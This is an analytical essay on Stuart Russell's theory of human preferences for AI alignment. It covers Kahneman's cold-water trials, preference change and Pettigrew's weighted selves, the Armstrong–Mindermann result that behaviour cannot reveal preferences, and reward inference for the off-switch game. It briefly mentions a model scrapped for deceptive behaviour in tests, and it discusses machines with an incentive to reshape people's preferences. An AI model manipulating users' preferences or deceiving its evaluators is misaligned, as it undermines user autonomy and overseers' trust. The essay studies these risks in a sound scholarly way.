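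The film test assumes completeness, since the viewer must prefer one life, prefer the other or be indifferent. *Human Compatible* illustrates transitivity with someone whose pizza preferences violate it. She prefers plain to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, so whichever pizza the robot brings, she would rather have a different one. Russell concedes that no machine can help with this part of her preferences. But she also prefers any of the three pizzas to going hungry, and a robot can act on that.

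Russell's later statements are less exact. In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that machines must act in people's interests while being uncertain what those interests are, but he returned to the word "preferences" a few minutes later. When Nathan Gardels, editor of the magazine Noema, objected that humanity has no agreed set of values to align machines with, Russell referred him to a passage in the 2019 book. According to the passage, as Gardels quotes it in *Human-Compatible AI*, machines should learn to predict "which life that person would prefer".

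In October 2026 Russell gave The Information an interview, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, about OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. According to a Ukrainian report on the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal, and that turning what people want into a clear mathematical objective is extremely difficult. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he recommends AI that is never completely certain of its goal and that serves all of humanity, not just one user. These remarks restate the second principle and leave the definition of a preference unchanged from 2022.

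### Careers and durians

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether humans really have preferences. One reason for doubt is that people often cannot answer simple questions about what they want. His example is Alice, who is about to finish high school. When a careers counsellor offers her a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner", she reasonably says she doesn't know.

Russell traces Alice's uncertainty to three sources: she may not know how she feels about coal dust and book dust, she can't work out how she would make the best of either career, and she doesn't know whether the local mine will stay open. A label like "coal miner" covers an enormous number of possible lives, some good and some awful, so Alice might be able to rank two particular lives even though she can't rank the labels.

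Some made-up scores show how far a choice can be from a preference. Suppose Alice gives 0.8 to a contented life in the library and 0.3 to a bored one, and thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of being contented. The library is then worth

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

She gives 0.9 to a life at a thriving mine and 0.3 to a life in which the mine closes. If she thinks the two are equally likely, mining is worth 0.60, and she chooses the library. Then she hears that the mine has a 70 per cent chance of staying open. Mining is now worth 0.72, so she switches to it, although she ranks the four lives as before. Russell concludes that such choices are indirect evidence of a person's preferences but do not constitute them.

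In the endnote on careers, Russell assumes that in each lottery Alice acts optimally once she has chosen. This is hard to accept because she won't, and Russell says elsewhere in the book that nobody has any idea what a rationally chosen life would be like. If Alice would be a superb miner with perfect discipline but a miserable one with the discipline she has, a machine that advises her needs to consider the miserable life.

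Russell uses the durian to explore a separate problem raised by Alice's doubts about coal dust. Some people think this fruit tastes better than any other, while others compare it to sewage. He avoided trying it before the book came out so that he could honestly say he didn't know which group he belonged to. He could find out by tasting one, or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love durian and people who hate it, but not by thinking about it. He takes this as a sign that he already has a preference and just doesn't know what it is.

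Decision theory can treat uncertainty about one's own preferences as uncertainty about the world. Someone unsure whether she likes durian can say that she knows she likes tasty things but doesn't know whether durian is tasty. She can then assign a probability to durian being tasty, as she would to any other unknown fact. Russell credits this method to the economist John Harsanyi, who published papers on games with incomplete information in the 1960s.

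Russell discovered after writing his chapter that the philosopher L. A. Paul had already used the durian for the same purpose in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In his summary, she suggests that uncertainty about one's own preferences is fatal to decision theory, and he sides with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who disagrees. Harsanyi's device answers the objection when the person already has the taste, but less fully when the experience gives her new tastes, because there is then no hidden fact about her present preferences for the experience to reveal.

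*Human Compatible* drops the original game's assumption that the human knows her reward function, and cites an algorithm by Lawrence Chan and colleagues for cases in which the person and the robot are both still learning what she likes. The robot may even know something about her preferences that she doesn't. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that detects that its owner, Harriet, has a strong genetic tendency to hate durian, which she is unaware of.

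The more readily Russell admits that people don't know their own preferences, the more he weakens the argument that machines will defer to them. The book does not discuss this problem at that point. In the off-switch game, the robot, Robbie, waits for the human, Harriet, to decide only because her decision gives it information about her preferences. Her decision is less informative if Robbie knows those preferences better than she does.

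People can also be wrong about what they like. Harriet might be sure that she hates durian and avoid it for years, then find it sublime when somebody slips a piece into her fruit salad. A robot that had watched her consistently avoid durian would have wrongly concluded that she disliked the taste. Russell infers that a robot cannot assume people's actions reflect accurate knowledge of their preferences, since some actions rest on prejudice or fear of the unknown. A tactful robot could point out to Harriet when hers do.

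Pointing it out is a modest form of help. Overruling Harriet's stated wishes is harder to justify, because her ranking of future lives also covers how others treat her. She may well rank a life in which a machine hides durian in her food below one in which she never tastes it. If the ranking left out such preferences, a machine could justify overruling almost any stated wish by claiming that the person would think differently once she had seen the films.

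### Sixty seconds of cold water

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate and former colleague of Russell's at Berkeley, raised a more radical objection. His experiments convinced him that each person has two selves with conflicting preferences. The experiencing self feels each moment, while the remembering self looks back over the whole episode and decides what to do next. If the two disagree, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to satisfy the person's preferences.

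In the simplest experiment, people put a hand into cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 degrees Celsius. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds at 15 degrees, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most participants chose the longer one, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

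Kahneman's explanation is that memory gives little weight to how long an experience lasts and most weight to its most intense moment and its end. Suppose that a second at 14 degrees feels like −2 and a second at 15 degrees feels like −1, and that the remembering self averages the worst moment and the last.

| Trial | Sum of all moments | Worst moment | Last moment | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
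| 60 seconds | −120 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 60 + 30 seconds | −150 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |

The longer trial has more total discomfort but less on average. Russell describes Kahneman as ambivalent about the result. Kahneman wrote that the remembering self "simply made a mistake", but he also thought that no theory of well-being could ignore what people want.

Russell replies that no law obliges anyone to value an experience by adding up its moments. Suppose Harriet can have either of two sequences of pleasure:

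[10, 10, 10, 10, 10] or [0, 0, 40, 0, 0].

The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40. She may still prefer the second, perhaps because she cares most about the best moment, and Russell sees nothing irrational in that. He adds that it would be absurd to make someone who has tried both Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi drink Coke because a secret meter had recorded more pleasure from it.

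This reply has consequences for assistance games, which score a life as a discounted sum of rewards, a method Russell says nobody has to use. Discounting cannot explain Harriet's choice either. With a discount factor γ, the first sequence is worth 10(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) and the second 40γ², and the first is larger for every value of γ. If the numbers in the sequences are her rewards, the game cannot represent her preference. Including her history in the state can fix this, as with the hundredth sniff of the rose, but then a reward no longer measures how a moment feels.

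In *Human Compatible*, Russell acknowledges that adding up rewards began as a mathematical convenience and that rationality does not require it. The book's definition of preferences was therefore already broader in 2019 than the model it was meant to support.

Harriet's sequences show that a person can reasonably reject the sum, but they are not much like the cold-water trials. Each of her sequences is better than the other at some moments, so she can accept worse moments in exchange for better ones. The longer trial has no good moments to compensate for the extra 30 seconds, so a preference for it has to rest on something else, such as a milder memory.

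Russell does suggest that memories count, because the memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, can help someone through years of drudgery. The remembering self may therefore be judging an experience partly by what it adds to later life. That is plausible for a wedding but less so for half a minute in a laboratory, where it seems more likely that people misremembered how much discomfort they had felt. If so, they are like Harriet before the fruit salad, and a machine should treat their choice as an error.

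The film test cannot settle which of these readings is right, because a viewer would judge the two films afterwards, from memory, so the answer would always come from Kahneman's remembering self rather than the experiencing self. The experiment was already close to a film test. Its participants lived through both trials in full, seven minutes apart, and then preferred the longer one. If people neglect duration when they remember 90 seconds, they may also neglect it when they remember 90 years.

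### A ranking that nobody can observe

In his answers about careers and durians, Russell treats a person's hesitation or odd behaviour as poor evidence about a ranking that she has anyway. This defends the concept of a preference against cases of ignorance, error and badly described options, but it does not show that the ranking exists. To show that, Russell relies mainly on the reader's imagination, saying that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the films had supplied every detail. This is easy to believe if the choice is between a happy life and a life in prison, but harder if both lives are decent and differ in almost everything.

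He concedes that nobody could carry out the test. He also says, in explaining his third principle, that a preference would probably be meaningless if it had no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice. A preference between the films easily meets this condition, because the choice between them is itself hypothetical. A machine, however, sees only what people actually do, and two people who would choose differently between the films might behave identically in every situation they ever meet. The definition therefore specifies what the machine should satisfy but leaves for later the question of how the machine could learn it.

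Russell also has a weaker fallback claim. If the aim is only to keep machines from causing a catastrophe, he says, it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when it is described in detail. Very few of the objections apply to this claim. Alice's uncertainty about coal and books, for example, doesn't extend to human extinction. But the weaker claim also justifies much less, since a machine given only information about which futures are catastrophic has no guidance on the ordinary choices for which people would buy it. Even for safety it leaves a gap, because a person deciding whether to switch off a robot can't watch the film of the future its plan would produce. She has to judge the plan from whatever she can understand of it at the time.

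Some pairs of lives may have no ranking. Suppose the films show Alice one life as a nun and another as a surgeon, and she cannot call either better. Completeness implies that she is indifferent between them. Philosophers test this by slightly improving one life, for instance by giving the surgeon an extra week's holiday. If Alice was indifferent before, she must now prefer the surgeon's life, because it is better than one she considered exactly as good as the nun's. If she still can't choose, she was never indifferent, so her preferences violate completeness.

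No single utility function can describe her in that case, because it would have to give the two original lives equal scores, and the holiday would then make one score higher. As with the pizzas, the machine can still act on the comparisons she can make, avoid any life she ranks below another available one, and leave the rest to her. This approach gives up the idea that a person's preferences always determine what is best for her, and critics of expected utility would later argue for giving up much more.

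Russell attaches one condition to the test. He writes that the choice between the films has an answer "based on who you are now", just as there is an answer to whether you will like durian. But watching the films would change a person far more than tasting a durian changes most people. Each film would be a virtual experience of an entire life, and Russell says in the same chapter that every experience modifies a person's preferences. If Alice watched the nun's life first, she would have experienced decades of prayer before she watched the surgeon's. If she watched them in the other order, she might give the opposite answer. Her choice would be based on who she is now only if she could learn everything about both lives from the films without being changed at all.

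## Russell on preferences that change, 2019 to 2022

Russell thinks people's preferences change all the time, and a film that changes its viewer is an extreme case. In a section of *Human Compatible* called "Time and change", he writes that no sensible person today would want the preferences of second-century Rome, with its gladiators, slavery and massacres, and that people in the future may find today's treatment of animals just as repulsive. He therefore argues that machines should not be permanently tied to one period's preferences. Russell thinks his three principles already prevent this, because they tell machines to serve the "current preferences of current humans" rather than an idealised set of preferences or those of designers who may be long dead.

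Individuals' preferences change too. Biology explains why nearly everyone avoids pain and hunger, but Russell attributes most other preferences to family and culture. He suggests that children infer the preferences of their parents and friends, through something like inverse reinforcement learning, and then adopt them. Adults' preferences keep changing under the influence of the media, governments, employers and their own experiences. As an example, he says that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as genocidal sadists.

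### Update and change

Russell distinguishes preference updates from preference changes. Harriet updates her preferences when she learns more about what she already prefers, as she would by tasting durian. Her preferences change when she comes to prefer something else for reasons other than new evidence about her existing preferences. His extreme examples are changes caused by drugs and brain surgery.

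Preference change raises a puzzle about rationality. If Harriet prefers A to B, and knows that some experience would reverse that preference, why would she choose the experience? She would then pick B, which she does not now want.

An invented example shows why it matters whether an experience reveals Harriet's preferences or changes them. She scores option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5, and the experience is equally likely to raise A's lead from 0.1 to 0.4 or to put A behind by 0.2. If the experience only reveals what she preferred all along, she should welcome it, because half the time it stops her from choosing an option that is worse by 0.2, for an average gain of 0.1. If it changes her preferences, she will still switch to B half the time, but by her present scores she loses 0.1 with each switch, for an average loss of 0.05. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so a machine that only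 observes her could not tell which had happened.

Not every change of taste is a change in this sense. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls telling his brother that he might learn to like broccoli. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The reply is funny because the brother wants to enjoy his food, now and later, and learning to like broccoli would change only what he enjoys. Russell defines a preference as a ranking of whole future lives. Such a ranking can place a life of enjoying broccoli above a life without it, so a person can have a good reason now to acquire a taste. Russell's puzzle remains only where the experience would change how the person ranks whole lives.

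### Ulysses, the patient and the people of 2099

Russell illustrates the conflict between a person's earlier and later preferences with the legend of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing. Their singing lured sailors onto the rocks, so he told his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later plea to be released. He wanted them to respect the preferences he had before the song over those he would have during it.

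The problem is harder in medicine, where people's preferences about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. Setting aside patients whose minds are failing, Russell asks whether the preferences of the healthy person or those of the patient should count, but he does not answer. The update/change distinction helps in part. A patient may have discovered that life with the illness is more bearable than she had imagined, in which case her later wish is better informed. But illness can also change what she cares about, and then neither wish is a correction of the other.

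In an endnote, Russell considers people in 2019 who build machines to respect 2019 preferences, to protect them from the "shallow and ill-considered" preferences of people in 2099. He compares this to a constitution that nobody may amend. He thinks the people of 2099 should be able to override the built-in preferences if they decide to after suitable deliberation, since they and their descendants have to live with the consequences.

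Ulysses would also have had to live with the consequences, if only briefly, yet his earlier preferences take priority. The difference is that his later preferences came from bewitchment, while those in the other case came from deliberation. A rule based only on timing, such as "serve the earlier self" or "serve the later self", cannot give both of Russell's answers.

This is also a problem for the instruction to serve current preferences, which excludes the dead but leaves open what a machine should do today about Harriet's life in ten years. Her current ranking covers her whole future. A machine that served only this ranking would have a reason to stop her from changing her mind, as the sailors did for Ulysses, and her current preferences would become permanent. If the machine instead served whatever she will prefer in ten years, it would have a reason to give her preferences that are easy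 to satisfy. Russell identifies this second danger and compares it to social-media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks. Researchers later called a situation in which a machine scores higher by changing what people want an influence incentive, and from 2021 they tested whether such systems do change what people want. Near the end of the book, Russell also predicts that regulators will prohibit designs that consistently manipulate preferences.

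### Why a ban on changing preferences fails

Russell calls it "completely impossible" to protect people's preferences by forbidding machines to alter them, because machines change people's experiences and therefore their preferences. A machine that strictly obeyed such a ban would be useless. A robot that cooks dinner every night, for example, will probably affect how much its owner cares about cooking, even if its designers did not intend it to.

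Russell tentatively suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about the processes that may change their preferences. An example would be the view that people end up with better preferences after they travel widely, join a community that debates many moral traditions, or spend time alone thinking about the meaning of life. He deliberately says "processes" rather than "changes". If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, he argues, she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference.

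Russell calls such processes preference-neutral because someone who goes through one does not expect it to push her preferences in any particular direction. He compares this to running an experiment, where the experimenter cannot know the result in advance but still expects to be better off for having it. He acknowledges that neutrality is not enough, giving the example of people hitting themselves on the head, which few expect to improve their preferences.

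Russell uses the idea to criticise nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented that steer people towards options such as saving for retirement. If the new behaviour continues after the nudge has gone, either the person's preferences or the mental processes that turn them into actions have changed. The nudge's designer also had a particular idea of a better life. Russell thinks this conflicts with what Harsanyi called preference autonomy, which seems to entitle everyone to their own preferences. He would rather have tools that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions and help them act on the preferences they already have.

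Russell expects people to go further. Schools might have every pupil live for a few months in two other cultures, and governments might then try to make citizens more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious. He finds the idea of using machines for this tempting but advises "extreme caution".

### Is any process neutral?

Russell gives no formula for neutrality, but one natural version is to write u(x) for a person's score for a life x before the process and u′(x) for her score afterwards. The process is neutral if, for every x,

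E[u′(x)] = u(x),

where E is the average over everything she thinks might happen to her. The experience that raised or lowered A's lead by 0.3 passes this test. It passed whether it revealed Harriet's preferences or altered them, and yet by her present ranking it helped her in one case and harmed her in the other. So the comparison with an experiment works only for updates. An experimenter expects to be better off because there is a fact to discover and knowing it will improve her decisions. If a process creates new preferences, there is no such fact, and "better off" needs a standard that neutrality does not provide.

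Russell's examples of neutral processes are not clearly neutral. People who want to send teenagers abroad usually expect them to come back more tolerant, and parents who object may expect the same. A devout family could see a seminar on many moral traditions as a fairly reliable way to weaken their own. Russell admits that some people may strongly disagree that these processes are neutral.

Another problem is that Robbie, Harriet's robot, can predict changes in her that she cannot. She may have no idea how a year of travel will affect her, while Robbie, who picks the countries and the people she meets, has a very good idea. The process is neutral by her expectations, but Robbie is still steering her. One could require that Robbie be unable to predict the direction of the change either. But a machine that understood people well could predict some effect of almost anything it did, so this requirement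 comes close to the ban that Russell had just called impossible.

Nor do people's wishes about their own preferences always concern processes. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything and cannot understand why anyone values frivolity. Giang does not want to give up his preference for seriousness, but he would like it to be slightly weaker, as it is in his friend Gail. Russell would say that Giang must already value frivolity a little. In Pettigrew's description he doesn't, and he wants a change in a particular direction all the same. (Russell says only that such a wish "often" amounts to having the preference already, which leaves room for Giang.)

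The larger difficulty is that meta-preferences also change. Pettigrew points out that they often change together with the preferences they are about. Someone who is happily childless may also be glad that she prefers childlessness, and after having a child she may be equally glad that she prefers parenthood. Asking which preferences she would like to have does not settle anything, because her answer depends on when she is asked. We would expect this on Russell's account of childhood, since a child who absorbs her parents' preferences will presumably also absorb their views on travel, argument and solitude.

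A machine could exploit this by first making Harriet more relaxed about being influenced and then influencing her with her permission. Designers could prevent this by having the machine follow only the meta-preferences she held before it arrived. That rule works for Ulysses, who gave his orders before he could hear the Sirens, but over a lifetime it would bind Harriet to whatever views on personal growth she held when she bought the robot.

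Her later approval is no better as a test. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses a worry that L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about judging a nudge by whether the person later considers it legitimate. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes her values, she may approve only because of that change. His book gives a starker example, in which a woman has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait, but Pettigrew denies that this is a good reason to conceive now.

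### Adding up the selves

Russell cited a draft of Pettigrew's book in 2019 and the published version in his later essays. Pettigrew wrote it after years of wondering whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might change his values, and he didn't know whether to decide by his present values or the ones he would have as a parent. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes his answer, which is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than one unified person.

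The collective decides by a weighted average. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the scores that a person's past, present and future selves give to an outcome, then the score that should guide her decision is

U = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + α₃u₃,

where the weights α are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Only values go into the average. For beliefs about the world, Pettigrew has her use her current ones, because all her selves are trying to get at the same truth and her present beliefs can already take account of the evidence. Values have no such common target, so a self whose values she ignored would have a complaint.

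In his main example, Aneri has to choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. Police work allows little independence, and at present she would find it frustrating. She also knows that people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so that as an officer she would probably come to value conformity more and enjoy the job. Her past and present selves score a police career at 2, and the self she would become in the police scores it at 18. All her selves score conservation at 6 if she takes that job. The result depends on the weights:

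| Weights (past, present, future) | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Present self only (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| Future self only (0, 0, 1) | 18 | 6 |
| Equal (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 7.33 | 6 |
| Mostly present (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 5.2 | 6 |

She should join the police only if her future self has a weight above one quarter.

Pettigrew lets people give less weight to a self that is distant in time, because it shares fewer memories and beliefs with their present self, and less weight to a self whose values are distant from their own. Past selves can earn weight through what they did for the present one. His counterpart to Ulysses is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, because his values at retirement are far from his present ones and so count for less. They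 would count for even less if they became more extreme.

Pettigrew wrote for people making their own decisions. Giving the rule to a machine that can influence Aneri brings back the influence incentive. With a weight of 0.2 on the future self, police work wins as soon as that self's score exceeds 22, so a machine that could make her ecstatic about conformity could justify sending her to the police academy. Reducing the weight of selves with distant values protects her, but only if the weight falls fast enough. Writing k for the future score, conservation stays ahead as long as

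α₃(k − 2) < 4.

At a score of 42, for example, the weight must be below 0.1. The machine would also have to learn the weights from Aneri, and nothing prevents it from influencing them too.

The rule has two further requirements that matter for Russell. It needs the scores of different selves to be on a common scale, which the axioms behind utility functions do not provide. Pettigrew also finds that the verdict can depend on how finely the outcomes are described, so he proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. Russell's two films would be detailed enough, but nobody can make them.

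### From a section of the book to a list of open problems

In "If We Succeed" (2022), Russell calls the way preferences change with experience "plasticity" and places it among the unsolved research problems that involve philosophy and the social sciences. He restates the puzzle about A and B in general terms, saying that a change of preferences is hard to explain as rational because it makes one's future self less likely to satisfy one's present preferences. He adds that the subject cannot be avoided, because newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults, so nearly everything an adult wants is the product of earlier change. This makes it difficult to treat change as a corruption of an original set of preferences that a machine could protect.

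Russell then asks which human a machine should help, H₂₀₂₂, H₂₀₃₅ or "some time-averaged H", and cites Pettigrew. In Aneri's case, these options correspond to the first three rows of the table, if the average uses equal weights, and their results differ. Russell does not choose among them.

Russell's other worry in the essay is that a machine might gradually change people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. He says societies already face this problem, since culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to comply with existing power structures. In 2019 he had made a milder comparison, to companies that shape customers' preferences through advertising and even chemical addiction. The political comparison raises a problem for his third principle that he does not discuss. If propaganda has worked, people's behaviour is evidence of the preferences it gave them, and a machine that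 accurately learned and satisfied those preferences would help to preserve the existing power structures.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the companion essay, calls plasticity "of great importance" and separates the philosophical problem it raises from the practical one. The philosophical problem is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and here too Russell cites Pettigrew. The practical problem is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences. The division is useful because the practical problem might be solvable even if the philosophical one is not. Designers could try to remove a machine's reward for manipulating Harriet without first deciding whether her present or future preferences should take priority.

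The 2019 book already contained almost all of this, including the puzzle, the question of whose preferences count, the machine's motive for changing them, the reference to Pettigrew and the idea that children learn preferences by a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The later essays leave out meta-preferences, preference-neutral processes and the assurance that the three principles accommodate change "in a natural way". They therefore do not mention the remedy Russell had proposed, but they are much shorter than the book, so the omission does not prove that he had given it up.

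Russell changed his emphasis between 2019 and 2022 but withdrew nothing, and both essays define the machine's task as satisfying human preferences. In 2019 he used the word "current" to answer the fear that machines would freeze one generation's values, although he conceded a page later that he did not know which of Harriet's preferences should prevail. In 2022 he repeated the concession but not the answer. The formal model had not changed, since θ was still fixed in the standard assistance game. An endnote in *Human Compatible* suggests, as a possible next step for the theory, a Harriet whose preferences have not yet formed, but neither essay supplies a model in which a machine's actions can change her preferences. The Dynamic Reward MDP would provide one in 2024.

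## Whether behaviour can reveal preferences, 2018 to 2025

Even if Harriet's preferences never changed, a machine would still have to learn them, and under Russell's third principle it would do so from her behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sören Mindermann of the Vector Institute in Toronto argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, however much of it the machine sees. They presented the paper at a machine-learning conference in 2018. They thank Russell and Hadfield-Menell in it, so the Berkeley group presumably knew the argument before *Human Compatible* came out.

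### One cup of tea, three explanations

What a person does depends on what she wants and how she turns those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process of turning wants into actions a planner, p. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy, which gives an action for every situation. The planner includes all of her intelligence, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

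Suppose Harriet, offered tea or coffee, takes tea. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

Observing more of a person's choices, in the same situation or in others, would not be enough to reveal her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by assuming that the robot already knows what she would do in every situation. They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Their first theorem states that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the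 reward function and return the policy.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because it also leaves the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. Several reward functions can also fit the behaviour of a rational person watched in only one setting, but watching the person in more settings narrows them down. The new ambiguity comes from not knowing how rational the person is, and watching them in more settings does not remove it.

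The possible loss is large. If the rewards for tea and coffee can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a robot that always brings tea could make Harriet lose as much as 2, which happens when she rates tea at −1 and coffee at 1. Tossing a coin to choose the drink cuts the worst-case expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can do better in general, because some reward function that fits the evidence always makes the expected loss at least half the maximum.

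### Why simplicity does not help

Two of the three explanations look silly, and a scientist would normally discard them by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner p and a reward function R, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running p on R produces the policy and adds only one short step to that program, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

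The silly pairs come very close to that minimum. The program for the indifferent pair writes out the policy and adds a reward of zero. The program for a crude version of the rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Under this pair, every mistake she makes counts as what she wanted. Negating both its planner and its reward produces the anti-rational pair.

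A sensible pair has to contain more information, because it must separate her mistakes from her wishes and give the size of each mistake. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good model of a bidder would need the size of the effect for each good. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that one could infer this from the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour differently, and participants in another changed their minds about which of two gambles was rational after hearing an argument.

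They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. Its complexity also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses it in a single symbol. Even without the conjecture, part of the result still holds, because simplicity gives no reason to think that Harriet pursues what she wants rather than its exact opposite. If (p, R) is the sensible pair, (−p, −R) fits her behaviour equally well and is about as long, since it differs only by two minus signs.

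People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They compare their result to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They say the result is "no reason for despair", since a few assumptions might be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

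### Lee Sedol's losing move

In *Human Compatible*, Russell agrees that a machine cannot infer preferences directly from behaviour. His example is Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, who lost a match in 2016 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and AlphaGo could sometimes detect this, but he still wanted to win. To learn his preferences, a machine has to know something about the thinking that produced the move.

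The Go example is persuasive partly because everyone knows what Go players are trying to do. The moves alone are also consistent with a player who wanted to lose but was extremely bad at choosing losing moves. People reject that explanation because of what they know about Lee, tournaments and people in general, which is the kind of outside knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs. Shared norms can supply some of it. Russell therefore accepts their conclusion and proposes a research programme in which AI researchers and psychologists would learn enough about human thought to infer preferences from actions.

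Russell also describes what such a model might contain. People act within a nested set of what he calls subroutines, each with its own short-term goal, rather than choosing at each moment among all the lives they could begin. Someone who is writing a sentence decides how to finish it and does not consider burning down the house for the insurance money. A machine that assumed the writer had weighed every possible action would infer that finishing the sentence was the best one. It has to identify which subroutine the person is in, what the person is trying to achieve there, and how that serves longer-term preferences.

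Russell finds it somewhat encouraging that people learn one another's values. But he acknowledges that people have an advantage over machines, because they can use their own minds to simulate someone else's.

### Learning the biases from data

A machine might instead learn the planner from examples. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues at Berkeley tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), published a few months before Russell's book. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, as people usually do. A machine that attributed the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

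Shah and colleagues knew about the impossibility result and tried two assumptions to get around it. The first was that the true reward is known in some tasks, so the machine can learn how the person plans in those tasks and apply that to others. The second was that the person is close to optimal, so they first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the person's behaviour.

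The researchers simulated twelve people moving around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of them also had random noise in their choices. A program inferred the rewards from their behaviour, and the researchers measured what percentage of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

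| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy demonstrator | Average over all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 98.1 | 8.7 | 71.9 |
| Network, assumed optimal | 87.3 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed noisy | 73.9 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 88.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
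| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a neural network plans less well than an exact calculation, and they judge that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. The loss did outweigh the benefit for all six demonstrators without noise. But for most of the noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did much worse than the learned planners, so its average is lower.

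The last row bears most directly on Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it shows that a machine can predict behaviour well while learning almost nothing useful about what people want. Without either assumption, the program inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal.

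### Treating every signal as a choice

Most later work kept some version of the assumption that people are roughly rational, and tried to get more out of it. Robots had been learning from demonstrations and from people's comparisons of two behaviours, but people also give away their wishes when they push a robot's arm aside, tell it off or line up their shoes by the door. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed to interpret all of these in the same way. The machine first asks what else the person could have done, and then works out what each of those options would have meant for its own behaviour. The probability that she picks option c from a set C is

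P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r is the reward of the resulting robot behaviour, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how rational she is. This rule is called Boltzmann rationality, and it makes better options exponentially more likely.

In the off-switch example, Harriet can press the switch, which stops the robot, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. Suppose the robot assumes that carrying on is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her, that stopping is worth 0, and that β is 2. If she presses the switch, the formula raises the probability that carrying on is worth −1 from 50 to 88 per cent. The robot can use this the next time it considers a similar action.

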